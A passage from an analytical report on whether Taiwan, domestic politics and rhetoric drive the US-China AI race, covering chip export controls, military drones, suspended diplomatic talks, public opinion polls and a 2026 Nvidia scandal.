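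Concern about China's overall power therefore seems to explain the controls better than the Taiwan dispute does. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because Taiwan is the most likely place for the American and Chinese militaries to fight. A planner worried about that war also wants China's military to have worse computers, whether or not the rule mentions Taiwan.

### Taiwan's own controls and China's search for independence

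Taiwan also restricts chip technology. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading foundry, to a list of buyers to whom Taiwanese companies can't send sensitive goods without a permit. Taiwanese officials have said that TSMC's foreign factories should stay about two generations behind its best factories at home. The schedule for TSMC's Arizona factories roughly fits this rule, but the time needed to build and equip them would cause a delay anyway.

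Chinese companies have already lost much of their access to TSMC. In 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made part in one of Huawei's AI processors, which export controls should have prevented. TSMC then stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, on Washington's orders. China may now end the remaining access itself. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to bar companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made in overseas foundries.

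Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council, takes this as a sign that Beijing does not want Taiwan for its chips, since a government hoping to capture TSMC's factories would have little reason to build an industry that doesn't need them. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because China would also need its own foundries if it expected a war to destroy TSMC's or expected Washington to keep tightening the controls.

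### Drones and decision software

The clearest links between Taiwan and AI appear in American military plans. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, said it would help overcome China's numerical advantage in ships, missiles and people. Congress provided about $500 million for its first year. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones and turn it into an "unmanned hellscape" that would delay an invasion for about a month.

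Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, have studied how to deliver supplies in the same war. Large ships with civilian crews would probably carry most of the food, fuel and ammunition, and China could easily find and sink them. RAND recommends considering small, cheap autonomous vessels instead.

Replicator reportedly delivered hundreds of systems rather than thousands by its deadline, but funding for this kind of weapon still grew. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon gave autonomous systems their own heading for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion for them, a little over 1% of the total. Some of that money would buy equipment useful anywhere, so the full amount is an upper limit on spending for Taiwan under that heading.

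China publishes much less. Its 2019 defence white paper describes "intelligent warfare" as approaching and lists opposing Taiwanese independence among the aims of national defence, but does not link the two. The Pentagon does link them in its annual reports on the Chinese military. It describes a Chinese goal of speeding up the adoption of networked and AI-based systems by 2027, and judges that reaching this goal would make China's armed forces a more credible tool against Taiwan. This is an American interpretation of Chinese intentions, and the Pentagon has some interest in describing a serious threat.

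Procurement records are better evidence because military units write them to buy things rather than to impress foreigners. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 AI-related contracts from eight months of 2020. They estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. About a third of the contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, and others were for analysing intelligence and predicting when equipment would need repair. The study covered only published contracts, so it missed the most secret ones. Contracts for equipment such as underwater drones also rarely state which war the equipment is for.

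The case for this route is therefore good for drones and much weaker for advanced AI. A drone needs to recognise a ship, which a small specialised model can do. Private investors, who were not preparing for a war in the Strait, put about 20 times as much money into American AI in one year as the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems. Both militaries have also shown interest in general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models. But the American contracts' combined maximum of $800 million is small compared with what the four companies spend on building their models, so the Pentagon's demand can explain little of their pace.

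### The suspensions of 2022 and 2024

China's reaction to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei is the best-documented case of the Taiwan dispute stopping US-China talks on other subjects. Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived on 2 August 2022. Three days later China's foreign ministry announced eight measures. It cancelled three sets of military talks, including calls between regional commanders and meetings on safety at sea, and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime and illegal migration.

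In November 2022 Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks, and in November 2023 they agreed to resume military talks, which had been suspended for 15 months. Taiwan was not the only reason the military talks took that long to resume. In early 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and China's defence minister refused to meet his American counterpart while under American sanctions.

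On 17 July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, after only one round. Its foreign ministry blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan. A month earlier the United States had approved the sale of about $360 million of attack drones to the island, so the sales China was protesting included autonomous weapons.

In both cases Beijing acted soon after the event and gave Taiwan as the reason, which is strong evidence of issue linkage. But the dispute may have harmed cooperation less than the suspensions suggest. American officials complained that China had not responded to their proposals for reducing nuclear risks, so Beijing may have hardly wanted the arms-control talks it stopped. The earlier bargaining example suggested that a government gives up talks more easily when it does not value them.

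In November 2024, while the nuclear talks were still suspended, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China still objected to the arms sales, but it was willing to make an exception for a short statement that required little of it.

### Arms sales in the bargaining of 2026

By 2026 the question was whether Washington would withhold weapons from Taiwan to protect its relations with Beijing. The United States approved $11 billion in arms for Taiwan in December 2025. China responded with sanctions on American defence companies and the military exercises mentioned above, but kept its trade truce with Washington. A further $14 billion package, including missiles, air defences and anti-drone weapons, has not gone ahead. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that Congress approved it in January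 but that the White House held it up.

Trump has discussed arms sales with Xi and has called the $14 billion package a possible "negotiating chip". This breaks with long-standing practice. In 1982 the Reagan administration assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, analysts thought the United States might delay the sale because the two were due to meet twice more that year, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026).

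Wu and Lai (2026), in *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*, quote Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence specialist, who thinks the delays come from manufacturing rather than politics, because American companies cannot make enough missiles while the United States is also using them in its war with Iran. Taiwan is waiting for almost $30 billion worth of weapons it has already ordered. Limited production explains the late deliveries well, but it doesn't explain why the president has not signed the new package, since signing would only add that order to the queue.

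Arms sales entered the bargaining, but it is much less clear whether Washington traded them for anything on AI. Xi told Trump at their May summit that mishandling Taiwan could bring the two countries into conflict, and the two governments agreed there to start talks on AI. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that they "didn't spend a lot of time talking about Taiwan" (Open Magazine, *Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026), and the American ambassador said that policy on the island had not changed. At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Xi proposed cooperation on AI and also warned of "great turbulence" over Taiwan.

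Beijing objected to American policy on Taiwan all year and continued the AI talks, but the package also remained on hold all year. The continued talks could be evidence against issue linkage, or Beijing may have kept talking because it was getting the delay it wanted. In the second case, linkage was working without anybody suspending anything. The leaders were due to meet once more in December, at a G20 summit in Miami. If Trump approves the package after that and Beijing stops the AI talks, the case for linkage will be much stronger. If the talks continue even then, the two governments have probably learned to keep AI separate from Taiwan.

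### Whether fear of losing could lead to an attack

Werner warns that China might try to take Taiwan if it feared losing the AI race, and Taiwan's chip industry would give China a specific reason to act. American companies need Taiwanese chips to gain a decisive lead, and China can reach Taiwan much more easily than it can reach data centres in Texas. China might therefore see a blockade of the island, or an attack on its factories, as the best available way to slow the United States down. Either would work better before factories in Arizona can replace the lost chips, which gives Beijing a reason to hurry.

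Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* makes a milder version of the argument, that American controls leave China cornered and looking for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that America's aggressive use of restrictions to keep China behind could trigger a conflict.

The most common reply is that China claimed Taiwan long before AI mattered. Xi treats unification as part of national "rejuvenation", and Hsiao argues that Beijing would want the island even if it brought no economic benefit. This is a good answer to the view that chips are China's main reason for wanting Taiwan, but a weaker one to the argument about timing, since AI could still lead Beijing to choose a particular year to act on a goal it has held since 1949.

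A second reply is that China could not use Taiwan's chip factories, which depend on foreign designs and machines. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories "not operable", and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML could disable the machines remotely. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that one side or the other would destroy much of the island's chip industry in a shooting war. But China would still have a motive to deny chips to the United States, and destroying the factories would do that just as effectively as capturing them.

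Denial would work slowly, however. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power and China has 15, roughly their shares in the sample of AI supercomputers described earlier. Suppose also that a blockade leaves each country with 10 new units a year from factories outside Taiwan. The American advantage would take two and a half years to fall from 5:1 to 2.5:1, and the United States would still be 60 units ahead. China would do better if its own foundries expanded faster than those in Arizona and South Korea, and worse if it lost more supplies than the United States did. According to the forum post, it is unclear which country would come out ahead, since both rely on Taiwan.

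Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's economic output by about 17% in its first year and America's by about 7%. It estimated losses of 9% and 3% for a blockade. A Chinese leader would have to be very afraid of American AI to accept such losses, and would also have to expect the attack to stop its development.

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine the danger more systematically in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They consider three scenarios in which a state might go to war over artificial general intelligence, and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. This fits the theory that a shift in power leads to preventive war only if it is large, sudden and fairly certain. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on the technology than to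 stop a rival from gaining one. If so, an American attack on Chinese AI projects is more likely than a Chinese attack on Taiwan to hold the United States back.

The paper's judgement is only an informed opinion, because no state has ever fought a war over AI. It also depends on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI notes that this creates a dilemma for government advisers, since convincing a president that AI will transform the world might also make a preventive attack more tempting. The paper is also about wars fought because of AI, so a war over Taiwan that began for older reasons, with AI as an additional one, could be more likely than its estimate suggests.

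### A shield or a target

The idea that chips protect Taiwan is older than the AI race. The journalist Craig Addison called them a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. The argument is that China will not attack because it would lose chips its own economy needs, and that the United States will defend the island because it needs them too.

Both parts are now getting weaker. The more advanced chips China makes for itself, the less it would lose in a war, and American export controls give it a strong reason to learn to make them. TSMC's new factories in Arizona also reduce what the United States would lose. This is one reason many Taiwanese are uneasy about the company's move to Phoenix, and why their officials want the newest technology to stay in Taiwan.

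Chips could also make the island a target. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan and the United States should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, so that Beijing would gain nothing from capturing them. A Taiwanese defence minister later said his forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the island's factories. The threat would deter only an invader who wanted the chips, and carrying it out would help an invader who wanted to hurt American AI.

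The record is inconclusive. China has not invaded Taiwan, but it also did not invade in the decades before Taiwan made important chips. China increased pressure short of war while the world depended heavily on TSMC. Wu and Lai report that China's air force flew about 5,448 sorties towards the island in 2025 and that China now practises a blockade in more of its exercises. From January to 12 November 2026 it flew 2,401 sorties, which puts it on course for about half the previous year's total. The AI race intensified in 2026, so if it were driving China's behaviour around the island, we would expect sorties to have risen. The fall may simply reflect three summits with Trump.

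Washington has also been less protective of Taiwan than the shield argument would predict. Hsiao argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance for the United States more than for China, because American companies need the island's factories and Beijing's claim never depended on them. The first half of this argument convincingly describes American interests. Yet the Trump administration has delayed an arms package and encouraged TSMC to build in Arizona. Faced with dependence on a dangerous place, it has put more effort into moving the factories than into defending the island.

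Hsiao would prefer Washington to use the dependence to make a business case for stability, both at home and in Beijing. Other reasons to defend Taiwan have nothing to do with AI. A Baker Institute report (2024) warns that Chinese annexation could lead several countries to seek nuclear weapons.

If Hsiao is right, the AI race worsens the Taiwan dispute more than the dispute drives the race, which is the reverse of the territorial explanation. But by the earlier bargaining argument, a more valuable island also gives Washington a stronger reason to race, so each could intensify the other.

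### The South China Sea and the Indian border

China has other territorial disputes, and Taiwan might not be typical of them. China claims most of the South China Sea, parts of which the Philippines, Vietnam and others also claim. China's coast guard patrols the disputed waters, and China has declared a nature reserve on a shoal that the Philippines also claims. In June 2026 Chinese coast guard ships began similar patrols off Taiwan's east coast. The United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines but not with Taiwan, and it has given the Philippine navy small uncrewed boats to monitor the South China Sea.

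This dispute has therefore spread some military technology, but it has not made the Philippines or Vietnam try to build advanced AI, because they lack the money and the chips. It also matters less than Taiwan in relations between Washington and Beijing. China gets no essential technology from the shoals, and Xi's public warnings to Trump in 2026 were about Taiwan.

India is a better test because it is large, has nuclear weapons and wants its own AI industry. In June 2020 a fight on its disputed border with China killed at least 20 Indian soldiers and four Chinese. Within two weeks India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, citing national security. Its army has since installed AI-based surveillance along its borders, and in 2022 its defence ministry presented 75 military products that use AI. The dispute pushed India away from Chinese technology and towards its own.

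Tension with China seems to have affected which apps and cameras India uses much more than how fast it tries to build advanced AI. The border clash did not start a race at the frontier, and India approved its modest national AI programme only in 2024, almost four years after it. Later that year the two countries agreed on border patrols and began to repair relations, but India did not cut the programme. In February 2026 China endorsed the AI declaration from the New Delhi summit, although the border was still in dispute.

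## What leaders say about winning, and what citizens want

If leaders race to win support at home, we would expect them to talk often about winning and citizens to approve. American leaders do talk this way, and Chinese leaders do too, though less openly. Polls support the explanation less well, because most Americans want their country to lead in AI but also want safety rules that would slow it down.

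### Plans and speeches

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition. It set goals for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Much of the plan is about factories, schools and hospitals, and it also calls for laws and ethical rules.

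Six weeks later Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share its knowledge, as it does with nuclear technology, though people who quote him usually leave this out. Russia has never been close to the frontier of AI, so the remark is better evidence of how Putin saw the stakes than of what Russia was doing.

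Xi Jinping emphasises different things about AI to different audiences. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China had to recognise its weaknesses in AI and become self-reliant in chips and basic software, and he warned of unprecedented risks. Three months later he asked officials whether every province really needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric cars. He would have little reason to ask that in public if simply appearing to race won him support.

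American policy uses the language of winning much more directly. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) quotes the plan's opening claim that the country is in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

President Trump's own statements in autumn 2026 were less consistent. On 14 September he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports that he also argued the United States must beat China. Around the time of Xi's visit later that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", without new guardrails, and that China wanted the same. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the United States far behind China.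 On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Americans voted in midterm elections on 3 November. If the domestic explanation is right, leaders should talk more about winning when their position is at stake. Yet Trump was most dismissive of the risks seven weeks before the vote and accepted guardrails around election day. He might have done this if he thought voters wanted caution. But there are too few statements to establish a pattern, and he was speaking to different audiences.

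### Who said "race, not wrestle"

The headline of *'Let's race, not wrestle'* (2026) shortens a remark Xi made at the White House on 24 September 2026. In English translation, he said that competition should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match that one side wins and the other loses. He was talking about US-China relations in general. On AI, he said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep its development under human control.

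Xi was speaking to his American hosts. The state dinner that followed included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, all of whom would gain from calmer relations or access to the Chinese market. China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, had also used the image in March 2023, when he compared the two countries to Olympic runners and accused the United States of trying to trip its opponent.

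Xi used the word "race" to reject the race frame, which presents AI as a contest between nations with a winner and a loser. Anyone who measures this framing by counting the word would therefore misread his speech.

### Measuring race language

The best-known attempt to measure how often the press describes AI as a race is *Mainframes* (2020), by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University. They analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles on AI from a seven-year period. The number that described AI as a competition rose, but their share of all articles about AI fell because other coverage grew faster. The articles date from before ChatGPT and the American chip controls, so the share may have risen since.

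There is less evidence about legislatures. Stanford's AI Index counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, about a fifth more than in 2023, but it did not separate talk of a race from talk of jobs or privacy. The study described earlier of CNN and Fox News transcripts measured how the two channels portrayed China, a related but broader subject.

The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* collects dozens of American statements and events from November 2017 to September 2023. It helps identify who described AI competition as an arms race and for what purpose. It can't show how common that description was, because the institute, a critic of large technology companies, chose the entries to support an argument.

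### Whether the talk creates the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race existed. Governments that believe they are racing may cut corners on safety and treat foreign researchers as enemies, which makes it harder to discuss shared risks. If a real race follows, it could end in conflict or in one group holding too much power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed describing AI as a shared project instead, and thought researchers could help change how people talk about AI.

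*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) contrasts American talk of a race to superintelligence with Chinese policies that focus on using AI in the economy.

The critique is plausible, and there are some examples of each side using the other's words as a reason to hurry. China's 2017 plan noted that developed countries were already treating AI as a national strategy. Four months after the plan appeared, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told a security summit that China would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

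It is hard to tell from these examples whether rhetoric caused the race, because the Chinese target Schmidt cited was real. Showing that it did would require cases where a government sped up because of what the other side said, and would not have done so because of what the other side built. Nobody has yet convincingly separated the two effects.

### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. If each country removes its rules because it fears the other will, both end up less safe, a result Abiri calls mutually assured deregulation. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, except that Abiri argues deregulation is a bad choice even for a country acting alone.

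That argument depends on three claims. The first is that leads in AI are too short to be worth the sacrifice, because rivals catch up within months. The second is that good rules don't have to slow companies down and can speed them up by reducing uncertainty. The third is that deregulation harms national security, first through cyberattacks and disinformation, later through wider access to biological weapons, and eventually through systems that nobody can control.

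The claim about short leads fits the gap of three to eight months between American and Chinese models. But a few months could matter if AI improved very quickly at the end of the race, so the claim is weakest in the situation that most worries advocates of racing. The claim about innovation is weaker, since Abiri acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. A rule that made companies test a model for six months before release would presumably slow them down. The security argument is stronger, because a country that abandons testing becomes more vulnerable to its own models as well as to a rival's.

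Abiri also argues that the idea survives because companies want freedom from oversight, politicians want simple stories, and the public is ready to see competition everywhere. The last two reasons are hard to reconcile with what happened in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. If the race frame reliably won support for deregulation, the ban should have passed easily.

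### What companies gain from the frame

Technology companies have used competition with China to argue against several kinds of regulation. According to the AI Now Institute, Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2018 that privacy rights would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, answered calls to break up large technology companies by saying that China would not break up its own. At least seven entries in the institute's timeline are arguments against antitrust laws. One is a September 2021 letter from 12 former security officials. A week later, reporters revealed that the officials had ties to the industry.

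Describing AI as a race can also bring in public money. In 2023 the heads of Scale AI and Palantir, which both sell to the Pentagon, called for more military spending on technology and closer ties with the government.

Companies do not all want the same policy, however. In November 2025 Jensen Huang told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, and blamed Western regulation and China's cheaper energy. Nvidia has also argued that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Supporters of export controls cite the same race as a reason not to sell chips to China.

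Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that in September 2026 some leaders of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that Trump resisted because China might gain an advantage. He was using the argument about racing China against companies that are often accused of promoting it to politicians. Industry lobbying may explain much of how the argument spread, but it does not explain why Trump used it here.

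### Whether Americans want to win

American polls give very different impressions depending on the question. RAND surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025 and concluded that the public shared the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban sales of advanced AI chips to China, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters in May.

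Other pollsters have asked about the trade-off between speed and safety. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a September survey of adults.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of the US being "the world leader in AI development and use", from 0 to 10 | 72% gave at least 6, and 37% gave 10 |
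| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Importance of the US being "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence" | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| American Compass, May 2026 | Importance of "winning the AI race" | 32% very, 18% somewhat, 10% not important, 25% "AI is not a race", 15% not sure |
| Balara, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
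| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |

The RAND and Pew results are similar. In Pew's survey, 77% thought leadership was at least somewhat important, and in RAND's, 72% chose a score above the midpoint. The desire to lead is common but often mild. It also weakens when people can reject the idea of a race. A quarter of American Compass's respondents agreed that AI is not a race and that everyone benefits from technological progress.

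When polls ask people to choose between safety and speed, more people usually choose safety. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted in late September, in which 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Even among Republicans, 54% said too quickly. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

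The choice is harder for voters when a poll mentions that China might take the lead. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result. But in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) describes a Politico poll in which respondents were split on whether to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

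An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership in AI. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%. That increase could matter in a close election, but 50% still preferred limits.

Many Americans also believe that their country is losing. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index has been American. *People around the world see a winner on AI* describes a poll from the same month that put a different question to more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over half of the Americans in that poll called their own country the dominant AI superpower. Pew let people answer "not sure", and a third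 of them did. When the public is this uncertain, a politician could claim a gap that does not exist, as Kennedy did with missiles.

### What Chinese citizens want

Chinese citizens seem much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans do. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Online surveys in China reach mostly urban and educated people, and some respondents may be reluctant to criticise a technology that the government promotes.

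People can be enthusiastic about AI without wanting to beat the United States. Few polls ask Chinese citizens to choose between leading in AI and safety, and the seven-country experiment described earlier found a preference for safety and international rules. The Communist Party may gain from useful AI, as the theory of performance legitimacy predicts, but there is no good evidence that ordinary citizens are pushing the party to race.

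### Who gains votes

American polls suggest that winning votes is not why Trump opposes strong AI regulation. In September, 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) lists AI, tariffs and the Iran war as subjects on which Trump disagreed with voters. In a May survey by ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, 85% of Republican voters supported independent audits of advanced AI companies. The survey questions described the audits as a defence against national security risks, which probably raised support.

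The opposition has not gained much either. In Labow's report, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes another September poll in which Republicans had a small advantage. Voters who dislike a policy may not vote against the party responsible if they care more about prices or think the other party is no better.

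More Americans support denying China American technology than support moving fast on AI at home. In the American Compass survey, 58% wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China, and 70% agreed that the Communist Party controlled both private companies and the military, so helping one could help the other. In a Reagan Institute survey published on 3 December, 57% supported strict limits on sales of the most advanced chips and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip-export-control law now* (2026).

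A politician thus has more to gain from restricting China than from deregulating American companies. This only partly fits the explanation that leaders' domestic incentives drive the race. Export controls may intensify the race by giving China a reason to build its own chips, but they do not require the United States to build AI any faster.

### The Nvidia affair

The strongest recent case of domestic pressure began in early November 2026, when news outlets reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted Nvidia chips. Beijing denies that she is a spy and called the allegations "purely unsubstantiated", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen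 Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. The company's shares fell 10% before the market opened that day, and it named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim head, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). His resignation lasted 11 days, according to Betz's *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (2026), and he was chief executive again when Congress questioned him in December.

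Congress reacted within days. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, and lawmakers pressed for at least four bills, described in Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Comparing the bills with the suspected leak helps show how much lawmakers were responding to Megaspeed and how much they wanted to look tough in general.

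| Bill | What it would do | Would it address the Megaspeed case? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track where advanced AI chips are | Yes, it targets smuggling |
| Remote Access Security Act | Help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres | Partly, because Megaspeed is a foreign cloud company |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips | Hardly, because Megaspeed's suspected offence was already illegal |
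| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | No |

The administration was under pressure too. Lawmakers criticised Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, for failing to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies, and White House officials discussed whether to remove him. On 16 November his department issued the rule described earlier, which limits Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad.

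On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the administration allows some Chinese customers to buy. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain.

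### Outbidding or a real leak

There is good evidence that chips reached China. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports on an 11-hour closed interview with Huang on 1 December. Gregory Meeks, the leading Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which Huang had previously denied. Huang's prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. The admission is therefore stronger evidence against Nvidia's earlier assurances than against Megaspeed.

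The suspicion also predated the scandal. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Nvidia says the government never sent it a formal warning. Congress already had reason to see smuggling as a problem, but the scandal over a love affair made it much harder to ignore.

The bills also predated the scandal. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 30 April 2026 with three Democrats and two other Republicans as cosponsors. By July it was part of the Senate's version of the defence bill, and it would write an existing administration ban into law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the package had been in preparation for months and that criticism of Huang persuaded lawmakers to back it.

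Outbidding probably explains some of the speed and breadth of the response. The Match Act benefited from the outrage over smuggled chips, though it has nothing to do with them. Both parties joined in, and few lawmakers would have wanted to defend Nvidia that month. But the midterm elections were already over, so nobody would be competing for votes soon, and at least two of the bills dealt with a real weakness. Most likely, a genuine leak justified new rules, while the scandal determined when Congress acted and how much it added.

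Whatever the lawmakers' motives were, domestic political pressure in the United States also had an immediate effect in China. Reuters reports that Chinese AI companies hurried to rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad because they expected tighter rules.

### Belief and cheap talk

Leaders can give the same speech out of fear or to win votes, so their motives are easiest to judge when the speech loses them support. Trump kept citing China as a reason not to slow down on AI while two-thirds of adults disapproved of his handling of it. This suggests that he believed what he said rather than that he was simply seeking votes, although a wish to please technology companies or the stock market would also explain it.

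Private statements would be better evidence, because they can differ from public ones. Huang told the Senate in December that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. Banks replied that this contradicted what Huang had told senators in their offices. Historians may one day compare presidents' speeches with their private papers, but almost all the evidence now available on the AI race is public.

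Friendly language is just as hard to interpret. At the White House, Trump said the two countries had "never gotten along better", and Xi praised "Sino-US friendship", while American chip controls stayed in place. A government that planned to race would also want its rival to relax, so it could sound as friendly as one that planned to hold back.

Still, the summit shows that leaders do not always try to look as if they are racing. Trump probably risked little by being friendly. Before his trip to Beijing in May, 66% of respondents to the American Compass survey wanted him to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation, and 12% wanted a hard line. Even among the respondents most hawkish on China, 55% wanted such a deal.

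## The US-China talks on AI from 2024 to 2026

All three supposed drivers of the race were present in 2026. Dozens of governments were funding their own AI programmes, Washington and Beijing disagreed about arms for Taiwan, and American politicians were competing to sound tough on chips. Even so, the United States and China resumed the AI talks that had lapsed in 2024 and reached several small agreements.

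### Geneva and Lima, 2024

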